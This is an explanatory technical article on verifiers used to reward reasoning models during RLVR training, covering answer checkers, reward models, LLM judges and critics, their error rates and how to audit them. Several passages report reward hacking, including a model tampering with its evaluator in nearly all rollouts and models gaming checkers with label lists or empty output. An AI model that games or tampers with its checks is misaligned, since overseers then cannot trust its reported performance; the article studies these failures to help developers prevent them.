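# Verifiers in reasoning-model training: how answer checkers, reward models and LLM judges fail, and how to audit them

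## What a verifier does in training, and how it can be wrong

When a large language model is being trained, a verifier sets the reward for each answer. It may be a short program that compares a number with an answer key, a suite of software tests, or another language model that scores the answer. Developers use verifiers mainly to train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length in text before giving a final answer. The model attempts many problems, the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well.

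The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe by Lambert and colleagues for the later stages of training a language model. It spread after *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reported that a model trained on rule-based rewards alone had improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a hard American school mathematics competition. Most open reasoning models now depend on RLVR, and therefore on checkers that can be wrong. Answer keys contain mistakes and string comparisons miss equivalent answers, but training still uses the resulting rewards.

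### The training loop

Each training step starts with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy (the language model being trained) samples several complete answers, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns. The verifier gives every rollout a reward, usually 1 if it accepts the answer and 0 if it rejects it. An update then adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more likely and low-reward ones less likely, and the next batch goes to the updated policy.

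Each step of DeepSeek's run used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps. That required about 5.3 million verdicts, far more than any team could read. A checker with a 1% error rate would have assigned about 53,000 wrong rewards.

DeepSeek's update rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares each rollout's reward with those of the other rollouts for the same prompt. The result is the rollout's advantage:

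A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and G is the number of rollouts in the group. A positive advantage raises the probability of the rollout and a negative one lowers it. With a single reward per answer, every token (a word or piece of a word) in the rollout gets the same advantage, so training reinforces bad reasoning that happens to end in an accepted answer as much as good reasoning. The full GRPO objective also clips how far one update can move the policy and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but neither the clip nor the penalty depends on whether the answer was right.

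An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network alongside the policy to estimate how much reward a partly written answer will earn. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this network the value function, or the critic, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses "critic" in this sense when it describes GRPO as doing without one. People who work on verifiers use "critic" to mean a language model that writes out the faults it finds in an answer. That model helps set the reward, whereas the value function is part of the algorithm that processes the reward.

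To see how an error affects the formula's output, suppose the policy produces a group of eight rollouts and two are correct. With an exact verifier, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73. The table compares this case with four others.

| Group of eight rollouts | Accepted | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
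|---|---|---|---|
| Two right, no verifier error | 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Two right, one wrong answer also accepted | 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Two right, one of them rejected | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| None right, one wrong answer accepted | 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| All eight accepted | 8 | 0 | – |

When the verifier accepts one wrong answer along with the two right ones, all three get an advantage of +1.29, so the update reinforces the wrong answer as much as the right ones. The two right answers also lose a quarter of the advantage they would have had. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two right answers, that answer gets −0.38 and the policy becomes less likely to repeat it.

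Mistakenly accepting a wrong answer does the most harm when no response in the group is correct. On a prompt too hard for the policy, an exact verifier gives all eight responses a reward of zero, so the group has no effect on the weights. If the verifier mistakenly accepts one of them, training reinforces that wrong answer as strongly as a group of eight can reinforce any single response. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier error, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

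### What can serve as a verifier

An answer checker is a program that extracts the final answer from a rollout and compares it with a stored reference answer. An execution-based checker runs the rollout, for example by running code against tests or a formal proof through a proof checker such as Lean. An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained model that scores a whole solution; the one in *ScalePRM* (2025) reads a problem and a solution and outputs yes or no for whether the answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) is trained to score each step. An LLM judge is a language model that returns a verdict or score, with or without a reference answer. A rubric is a list of criteria that such a judge marks one by one and combines into a reward. A critic, in the fault-finding sense, writes objections that a verdict can be based on. These verifiers differ in how much compute they need, which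 tasks they can cover and which mistakes they tend to make.

### False verdicts and two kinds of reward

A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a right answer that it rejects. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the verifier in use with a hypothetical one that is always correct. The verifier reward is the average reward the policy gets from the verifier in use, and the oracle reward is the average that the always-correct verifier would give the same outputs.

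Training pushes up the verifier reward, while the developer wants the oracle reward, which as a rule nobody can compute during training because a perfect check is too expensive or does not exist. (Egashira and colleagues used arithmetic problems for their experiments so that they could compute it.) The two quantities are related by simple bookkeeping:

verifier reward = (share of answers that are right × share of right answers accepted) + (share that are wrong × share of wrong answers accepted)

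Suppose the policy is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The average verifier reward is 0.475 + 0.05, or 0.525. Later in training, the policy is right only 40% of the time, but its wrong answers have shifted to a style that the verifier accepts 60% of the time. The average reward is now 0.38 + 0.36, or 0.74, so it has risen by 21.5 percentage points even though accuracy has fallen by 10.

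Random error cannot cause a shift like that, from 10% to 60%. An error is random if, among responses that are equally correct or incorrect, its probability does not depend on the question or the response. Its rate therefore stays the same as the policy changes. Systematic error depends on some feature of the question or response, such as its format, its language, a particular word, or how close a wrong number is to the right one. A policy can learn to produce such a feature more or less often, which changes the error rate during training. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can learn to produce it reliably. Youden's index J (the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted) predicts much of the effect of random errors on learning, but it predicts the effect of systematic errors much less well.

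All of these terms depend on what the designer counts as "right". Gupta and Joshi note that if the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct final answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive. A checker that compares only final answers can have a low error rate simply because flawed reasoning isn't counted as an error.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking is raising the verifier reward without doing the intended task, or at its expense. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) was the first formal treatment. It calls a true reward and a proxy for it hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders. In its example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would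 prefer the bedroom and kitchen. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom also omits the kitchen, but it never reverses the owner's ranking, so a proxy can omit part of the task without being hackable.

A proxy reward is nearly always hackable when policies can mix their behaviour freely. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards is constant. Suppose a verifier grades a single question and accepts one wrong answer. Policy A answers correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer that the verifier rejects. Policy B answers correctly 50% of the time and otherwise gives the wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Switching from A to B raises the verifier reward from 0.6 to 1.0 but lowers the oracle reward from 0.6 to 0.5, so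 this one false positive makes the verifier hackable.

The theorem is about what could happen. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, because two badly ranked policies may exist without training ever moving from the better one to the worse. They also showed that useful imperfect proxies exist for finite sets of policies, a theorem that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates in corrected form. The result is therefore no reason to abandon imperfect verifiers, but it does mean we can't call one safe merely because it makes few errors.

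Later papers define hacking by what happens in a particular run, but their criteria differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) identifies hacking by a rise in verifier reward while correctness falls. A model that gains ten points of real accuracy and then loses four to an exploit is hacking under the second definition but not the first, so two papers may disagree about whether hacking occurred because they define it differently.

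In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), with a PRM trained on 10,000 rollouts, the process reward on validation data kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then declined. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains why learned verifiers in general are prone to this. As the policy changes, the text it writes moves further from the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate to score it.

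### Where the error gets in

Gupta and Joshi locate four points in the loop at which a reward can go wrong.

**The reference answer** may be incorrect or incomplete, in which case even a flawless comparison rewards the wrong thing. The survey cites findings that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, are wrong, and that 62% of a sample of database-query questions have annotation errors.

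**Answer extraction.** A program has to find the final answer in the text and put it into a standard form before it can compare it with the reference answer. A checker that only matches strings may mark "0.5" wrong when the reference is "1/2", even though the two are equal. In one audit, four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Much of that spread comes from the checkers' settings.

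**The checker itself** can be wrong. Its tests may cover too few cases, or its comparison rule may be too loose. The same audit found a checker that accepts answers off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. LLM judges have approved responses that were just a single punctuation mark.

**Access.** If the policy acts in a computing environment, it may be able to alter the tests, the scoring code or the recorded result. In one experiment in the survey, a small model with write access to its evaluator ended up tampering in 99.9% of rollouts and solving 1.2% of its programming problems. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. It needs different remedies, though, because better tests don't help if the policy can overwrite them. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) therefore distinguishes tampering with the check from the subtler case in which the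 check runs unaltered but requires too little.

Rubrics can fail in a way that doesn't fit neatly on this map, because every verdict can be correct while the criteria leave out what matters. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore separately measures how often the training judge credits criteria that stronger judges reject, and how often even strong judges using the rubric prefer responses that judges without it rate as worse overall. Formal proof has the same gap. Lean certifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement expresses the intended problem.

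### A separate point of failure

*DeepSeekMath* writes the update of any such training method in terms of three components: the data source, the reward function and the algorithm. The policy is a fourth part of the system. The reward can be wrong even when the other three parts work correctly. In the group with three accepted rollouts, the policy had solved the problem twice, the question was well posed, and GRPO calculated its averages correctly, but one verdict was wrong. Nothing downstream could detect the error because the algorithm receives only the reward value, without the reason for it.

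Cleaner prompts, a larger model or a newer algorithm may improve a run in other respects without fixing the verifier's errors. Egashira and colleagues introduced the same kinds of verifier error under three successors and variants of GRPO and got similar results with each. The ordinary training curve doesn't help detect these errors, because it plots the reward the verifier assigns.

A verifier's effects depend on the policy, however. A policy too weak to produce the response that triggers a false positive cannot exploit it. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on models first trained on examples that included a little hacking. During reinforcement learning, two Qwen models took up hacking, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is similar in size, hacked little or not at all. A verifier that did no harm with one model may therefore fail with a later one, even if its code hasn't changed.

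### The early belief in rules

When RLVR was new, its main attraction over learned reward models was that rules seemed hard to game. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* called rule-based validation "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". *DeepSeek-R1* avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, arguing that they get hacked in large-scale training, and relied on rules to keep the reward reliable. It used a learned preference reward for general tasks, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final stage, because it had found that longer exposure could lead to hacking. This was good evidence that learned rewards can be hacked, but much weaker evidence that rules are reliable.

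*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the model, repeated that simple accuracy rewards leave little room for unintended optimization, but added that rules can fail in corner cases. Srivastava and Aggarwal made the strongest claim in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), writing that RLVR "effectively eliminates the risk of reward hacking" and that a model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker.

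A compiler reliably checks whether code compiles, and a test suite reliably checks whether code passes its tests, but the reward is supposed to track whether the program does its job. A deterministic checker can still be wrong about that. Determinism may even make the problem worse, because the checker repeats the same mistake every time the same response comes up, and a policy can learn to exploit a repeated mistake.

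*Tulu 3*, the paper that named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), trained models to obey checkable constraints on their responses, such as including certain keywords. When the penalty for drifting from the starting model was weak, some runs satisfied the checker with output that had no meaningful content. About a year and a half later, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* tested models on logic problems that require inferring a general rule from labelled examples. The deterministic checker worked as written, but it checked only whether the predicted labels were correct. Models trained with RLVR began listing the labels case by case instead of stating a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

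Researchers still disagree about how much training contributes to verifier hacking. *Wrong the Same Way* (November 2026) finds two accounts in the literature. According to one, RLVR tolerates false positives and any hacking is inherited from the base model, while according to the other, training amplifies the hacking.

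## Choosing what will grade the answers

A developer training a reasoning model can grade its answers with a program, an outcome reward model (ORM), a process reward model (PRM), an LLM judge or a critic. The choice depends largely on whether the task comes with a stored answer or a test suite, which lets a program do the grading. Otherwise a model has to grade, and people have to give it labels, a rubric or instructions.

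| Verifier | Reads | Needs beforehand | Returns | Cost | Usual errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program check | The final answer, or the code or formal proof that it runs | Reference answer, tests or formal statement | Accept or reject | Almost nothing for a short answer, more for a slow test suite | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form; accepts wrong code that the tests don't cover |
| ORM | Problem and whole solution | Many solutions labelled right or wrong, or ranked in pairs | One score | One pass through a model | Overrates solutions that resemble right ones, increasingly so as the policy changes |
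| PRM | Problem and solution, divided into steps | Labels for single steps | A score for each step | One pass through a model, but expensive labels | Overrates tidy, familiar steps; underrates sound solutions to hard problems |
| LLM judge | Problem and answer, often with a reference answer or rubric | A prompt, and usually the reference or rubric | A verdict or score | A call to a large model | Tends to accept answers that sound right |
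| Critic | Problem and whole solution | A capable model, sometimes example critiques | Written faults, which a further rule turns into a reward | Usually the highest, because it writes at length | Misses subtle faults, or objects to sound steps |

Small differences in the compute used per verdict add up. A critic that wrote 500 tokens about each answer would have produced about 2.7 billion tokens over the 5.3 million verdicts of DeepSeek's run. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) suggests lightweight or cascaded checks where volume is high. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute handles most answers and passes only the doubtful ones to a model that uses more.

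### One fraction, five verdicts

A student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s and writes 1/4. Her answer is right only by luck, because the same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4, when the correct answer is 13/32.

An answer check with the reference "1/4" accepts her work because it checks only the last line. An ORM probably gives it a high score too, because developers usually label ORM training data by checking final answers, which marks every lucky solution in the data as good. A sound PRM should give the crossing-out step a low score. An LLM judge's verdict depends on its instructions. It should accept the work if the prompt asks whether the answer matches the reference, and reject it if a rubric asks for a valid method. A critic should point out that crossing out a digit is not the same as dividing top and bottom by a common factor.

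A second student divides the top and bottom by 16 and writes the result as "0.25". A program that matches strings against "1/4" rejects this, although both the method and the answer are right. If these two solutions were the whole group in GRPO, the crossing-out would get an advantage of +1 and the proper division −1. Comparing numbers instead of strings would accept the second student's answer, but it would still give the first student's method full reward.

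### Which steps earned the reward

Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which steps in a long attempt deserve reward or blame. In Pan and colleagues' formulation, an outcome reward gives every token zero except the last, which receives the score for the whole response. Step rewards give a score to the last token of each step. Suppose a solution has twenty steps and goes wrong at the seventh. An outcome reward lowers the probability of all twenty, including the six good ones, and training can isolate the faulty step only by averaging over many other attempts.

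Hard problems make this worse. When nearly every attempt contains an error, one more failure provides very little information. Hard problems also produce more groups in which every rollout fails, so GRPO has no reward differences to learn from. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G rollouts in a group receive the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For p = 0.05 and G = 8, this is about 66%, and nearly all of those groups are complete failures. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how common such failures are for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Before training, 45.6% of prompts from a standard mathematics set and 82.9% from a harder one earned no reward at all. After a pass of GRPO training, the figures were still 39.9% and 78.2%.

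Step scores could help with both problems. They can locate the seventh step and rank eight failed attempts by how far each got before going wrong.

### Outcome against process: the early experiments

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) reports the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback. It used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. For outcome-based feedback, the model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer. For process-based feedback, it learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. At test time, each system wrote 96 solutions per problem and picked one by majority vote or with the help of a reward model.

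They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems with a wrong answer. They also measured trace error, which is the share of right answers where human raters found at least one wrong step in the reasoning.

| Training | Selection | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
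| Own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human-written, then reinforcement against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human-written, then reinforcement against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Outcome training came close on final answers and needed only a few tokens of human labelling per question instead of hundreds, but it left far more bad reasoning behind the right answers. The trace figures are noisy because they come from 200 problems per system and the raters often disagreed. Still, the first two rows keep the same order whether we count only the errors that both raters marked (7.9% against 4.8%) or any error that either rater marked (31.7% against 18.0%). The gap between 3.4% and 3.8% in the last two rows is too small to mean anything.

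Although the outcome reward model (ORM) was trained only on final answers, its scores for single steps agreed surprisingly well with human step labels. They matched those labels 85% of the time, but matched the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model can recognize a sound step more easily than it can work out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

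The next year, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with harder problems and far more labels. Human labellers marked about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a set of competition questions. For most of the project, they stopped at the first bad step. They mostly saw solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. In smaller trials, selecting solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

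The PRM estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the results, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. For example, step scores of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.95 give about 0.045. For each of 500 test problems, a fixed model wrote 1,860 solutions and each reward model picked one. The PRM's pick had the right final answer on 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the ORM's pick and 69.6% for majority voting. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, the PRM scored 72.9% and the ORM 63.8%.

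The two reward models had been trained on different data, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison. They used the large PRM to label identical sets of solutions for training smaller reward models, and step labels gave better results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large PRM also worked better than labels from checking final answers, because the PRM could give low scores to solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had found process and outcome supervision nearly tied, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to scale. In their account, a small amount of process supervision performs about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, and a larger amount performs better.

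Lightman and colleagues tested the PRM by using it to select among finished answers. They deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions against the PRM's scores. Selection leaves the pool of answers fixed, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including answers it scores highly by mistake. Uesato and colleagues did train against reward models, but only for up to five rounds of imitating the highest-scoring samples. That is much less optimisation pressure than the thousands of updates in a current run, so neither experiment shows that a PRM remains reliable when used as a training reward.

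### DeepSeek's case for rules

DeepSeek chose rules to grade reasoning tasks in a large training run. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that neural reward models can be hacked, and that retraining them as the policy changes takes computing power and complicates the whole pipeline. The rules for the paper's first model, R1-Zero, gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The format rule required the model to put its reasoning between set tags.

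DeepSeek also tried PRMs and lists three objections. First, there is no good general definition of a single step outside well-structured mathematics. Second, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, using a PRM in the training loop "inevitably leads to reward hacking". DeepSeek granted that PRMs are good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, which fits what Lightman and colleagues found. But it judged the gain in large-scale training too small to justify the extra computation. It gives no measurements to support this judgement, and adds that its failures do not prove the method unworkable.

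The company rejected some model-based verifiers, but it found that an LLM judge comparing an answer with a reference also resisted hacking, at least where the right answer is a phrase or a sentence. It found no verifier it trusted for long-form writing.

### The case for step rewards since then

Later evidence supports much of DeepSeek's caution. Liu and colleagues conclude that PRMs often beat ORMs at selection and search, but have no clear advantage in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes work better. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step-level feedback can make training unstable and produce needlessly long reasoning.

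Newer work instead proposes using the PRM only when the answer check provides no training signal. *VeriGate*, for example, uses ordinary GRPO when a group contains both right and wrong answers, and the PRM's step scores when every answer is wrong. In the second case, each step gets the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, relative to the group average.

The comparisons with simpler designs are more informative than the headline result. When Agrawal and colleagues replaced the answer check with the product of the PRM's scores, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached only 31.2% on GSM8K, against 71.1% with the answer check alone. Using the product only in groups where every answer had failed gave 71.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model scored almost the same with the product as with the answer check (92.0% against 92.3%), so the damage depends on the policy.

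The full method's benefit is modest. Averaged over the six tests, accuracy rose from 24.8% to 27.8% for the smaller model and from 42.0% to 43.6% for the larger. The paper reports average relative gains of about 20% and 12%, but small tests dominate those averages. At 7 billion parameters, the biggest relative gain, nearly 50%, came from one more correct answer out of thirty. On MATH problems at the smaller size, a corrected version of GRPO with no PRM scored 44.4%, compared with 41.6% for *VeriGate*.

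Other groups keep step rewards but drop the trained PRM. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) belongs to a line of work that estimates a step's worth by sampling continuations from it during training and counting how many succeed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a PRM makes the reward opaque and gameable again, after answer checks had removed both problems. It instead uses a program to check each step against the operation's declared input and output types. This method can't check ordinary prose reasoning, whose steps have no such types.

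### Whether step labels are needed at all

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome labels contain nearly enough information by themselves. Suppose a dataset records only a total reward for each solution. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match those totals as closely as possible, then uses it to fill in the missing step rewards. When this function is used to estimate how good a policy is, the error is at most on the order of

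H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / N)

where H is the number of steps, N the number of solutions, |R| the number of candidate reward functions, and δ the chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step and how often the policy that produced the data took it.

The result depends on coverage, measured here by how many times more likely the new policy is to make the same choices as the policy that generated the data. Suppose a chain has 20 steps with two options at each, the data came from a policy that chose at random, and the new policy always chooses correctly. The ratio is 2 for each step and 2^20, or about a million, for a whole solution. Older bounds used the larger number, and Jia and colleagues proved that the smaller one is enough. However, this improvement relies on different solutions passing through the same states.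 A language model's state is usually defined as the prompt plus every token so far, so two different solutions never end in the same state and the two ratios are equal. For long free-form reasoning, the theorem may therefore guarantee much less than the paper's abstract suggests.

The result also holds only "up to polynomial factors", which can hide a large difference in the number of examples needed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that, for solutions of n steps, learning a verifier from step labels takes about n/ln n times fewer examples than learning from outcome labels: 6.7 times fewer at 20 steps, and 21.7 times fewer at 100. This is compatible with the theorem, but it doesn't make step labels cheaper. Labelling all 20 steps in 6.7 times fewer solutions still takes about three times as many labels as labelling only the outcomes, and a program can often supply outcome labels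 almost for free.

Jia and colleagues' main theorem assumes a fixed dataset that already contains the good steps. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies learners that must find good steps by trial, and constructs a problem that is easy with feedback on each step but hard with outcome feedback alone. Training on problems that the policy almost never solves is closer to the second setting.

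Even a perfect step reward of the kind these theories recommend would reward the invalid step in the 16/64 case. Jia and colleagues prove that a policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal process reward. This function measures how much a step raises the expected reward above that policy's average from the same point. Crossing out the sixes would score well because nearly every continuation then ends in 1/4. The reward is optimal for reaching right answers, but a developer who wants valid reasoning still needs to judge separately whether each step is valid.

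Two papers from September 2026 help show when outcome labels can replace that judgement. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a verifier trained only to predict outcomes must learn information about the steps, provided it predicts well and the outcome depends closely on whether the steps are right. Lucky answers weaken that dependence. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), training a model on outcome labels alone slightly reduced its ability to choose among finished answers, but lowered its score by 9.6% on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step. Outcome labels may therefore be enough for choosing among answers, but step labels still help with finding errors.

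### Choosing by type of task

A sensible starting rule from Uesato and colleagues is to reward outcomes where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and to reward the process where it doesn't. A developer should also consider whether a correct result is acceptable when the process behind it was flawed, and how often the policy succeeds at all.

For short answers, the first grader to try is a program that compares values rather than strings. If it still rejects many right answers, an LLM judge that has the reference answer can recheck the rejected ones, though it will also accept some wrong ones. Where the method matters, as in teaching, a process reward model (PRM) or a critic can be added, but a correct final answer should remain a condition for reward. If every answer is wrong in most groups, easier problems should be tried first, then step scores for those groups only.

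Code should be graded by running tests in an environment where the policy can't alter them. Slow evaluation may limit training. DeepSeek held back from large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation took too long. A critic can check for faults that the tests miss, and running it only on programs that pass the tests reduces the compute it needs.

A proof checker such as Lean already examines every step of a formal proof and rejects the whole proof if any step is invalid, so a process reward model (PRM) adds little to the verdict. A PRM could still help train a policy that never completes a proof. Human effort is better spent checking the formal statement.

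An informal proof often has no final answer to compare, so the grader has to check the argument itself. A critic is probably a better first choice for this than a process reward model (PRM). *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing PRMs did worse than critics and usually failed to generalize to mathematics harder than GSM8K and MATH. *LeanPRM* (2026) tries to address these weaknesses by using Lean to produce step labels, then training a verifier for ordinary mathematical prose on those labels. This could make PRMs practical for proofs without paying experts to mark each line.

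For open-ended text, the remaining options are a judge with a rubric or a reward model trained on preferences. DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses, matched the preferred and rejected responses for length, and scored only the final summary shown to the user. It still trained against that model only briefly, and it relied on human-written examples where it had no reliable signal. Until a developer has measured how well its own judge stays reliable during training, a similarly short run is safer.

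## Checking answers, code and proofs by program

A program can grade an answer only after a developer has decided where in the response to look for it, how to normalize it and what counts as a match. Each of these decisions can make the program reject a right answer, and loosening the rules to accept more right answers can also let wrong ones through.

### From response to verdict

An answer checker first extracts the final answer. Training prompts usually include an instruction to put that answer inside a LaTeX box command, so the program can copy out its contents. The checker then normalizes the answer by removing details that shouldn't matter, such as spaces, dollar signs and units, and by standardizing how fractions are typeset. Finally, it compares the result with the reference answer.

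A checker can compare two answers as strings, numbers or algebraic expressions. A string comparison accepts them only if their characters are identical. A numerical comparison converts both to decimals and accepts them if they differ by less than a set tolerance. A symbolic comparison uses an algebra program such as SymPy to subtract one expression from the other and accepts them if the difference simplifies to zero, so it can recognize that (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1.

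The table shows how a right answer can fail the check at each point. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the examples with times, angles and combinations.

| Step | Reference | Right answer | Why the checker rejects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 12 | "There are 12 ways", with no box | The program finds nothing to compare |
| Normalization | 3 hours | 180 minutes | Removing the units leaves 3 and 180 |
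| String comparison | (2, ∞) | x > 2 | The characters differ |
| Numerical comparison | π/4 | 45° | The decimals are 0.785 and 45 |
| Symbolic comparison | C_n^4 (the number of ways to choose 4 things from n) | n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 | A parser that doesn't know the notation reads a variable raised to the fourth power |

Gupta and Joshi report that answer extraction alone can shift scores on MATH by up to 10 points. No algorithm can decide equality for every pair of expressions built from ordinary functions, so a symbolic checker must sometimes return a reward without having determined whether two answers are equal.

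Looser rules cause the opposite error, accepting wrong answers. A checker that deletes units will accept "3 minutes" when the reference is "3 hours". A relative tolerance of one part in ten thousand accepts 10,001 for 10,000, which would explain the off-by-one acceptances described earlier. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) found that two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of equivalent pairs.

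### How often the rules reject right answers

Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on a strong open reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and one general-science set. GPT-4o provided the reference verdicts, which agreed closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 1,000. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

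| Checker | Precision | Recall, mathematics | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl (mainly string matching) | 1.00 | 0.78 to 0.92 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 1.00 | 0.86 to 0.95 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.88 to 0.95 | 0.47 |

The near-perfect precision depends partly on how often the policy is right. On the hardest mathematics set, the Hugging Face checker had a precision of 0.988 and a recall of 0.877. If the policy was right on 70% of those questions, the checker accepted about 2.5% of the wrong answers. If the policy were right only 10% of the time and the checker's error rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 0.80.

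A checker's recall, the share of right answers it accepts, also depends on which model wrote the answers. The Hugging Face checker accepted 92% of right answers from models that reason at length, and a larger share from weaker models. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to stronger models solving complex questions whose answers the rules misjudge. A checker may therefore reject a growing share of right answers as the model improves during training.

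*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models marked them again, and the two agreed that 87,000 (38.5%) were right. The researchers read 200 of those by hand and found that 199 were right. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected answers, although the abstract describes it as a share of all responses.

The data from Huang and colleagues imply that a lower share of rejections were wrong. Their baseline guessed at random which of the answers rejected by the Hugging Face checker were right, and its precision was 0.17, so roughly 17% of those answers were right. The two studies used different checkers, questions and models, so developers can't assume either number applies to their own checker. In *TinyV*, the most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by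 formatting and then notation.

These rejections waste training data. Early in one GRPO run by Xu and colleagues, the rule checker marked every answer wrong in 50% of groups, while a language model marked every answer wrong in only 35%. So for 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but got no training signal from it.

### Asking a model about rejected answers

Both teams kept the rule checker and consulted a language model only after a rejection. If the rules have recall R, and the model accepts a share r of the right answers they reject, the combined recall is

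R + (1 − R) × r

On one training set, the rules had a recall of 0.935. The model, which checked only the answers the rules rejected, recovered half of the correct ones. That gives a combined recall of 0.968, which matches what Huang and colleagues measured. The model can also accept wrong answers that the rules rejected, and it never sees the wrong answers they accepted. This design therefore lowers false negatives but can only raise false positives. On the hardest mathematics set, the share of wrong answers among accepted ones rose from 1.2% to 4.6%.

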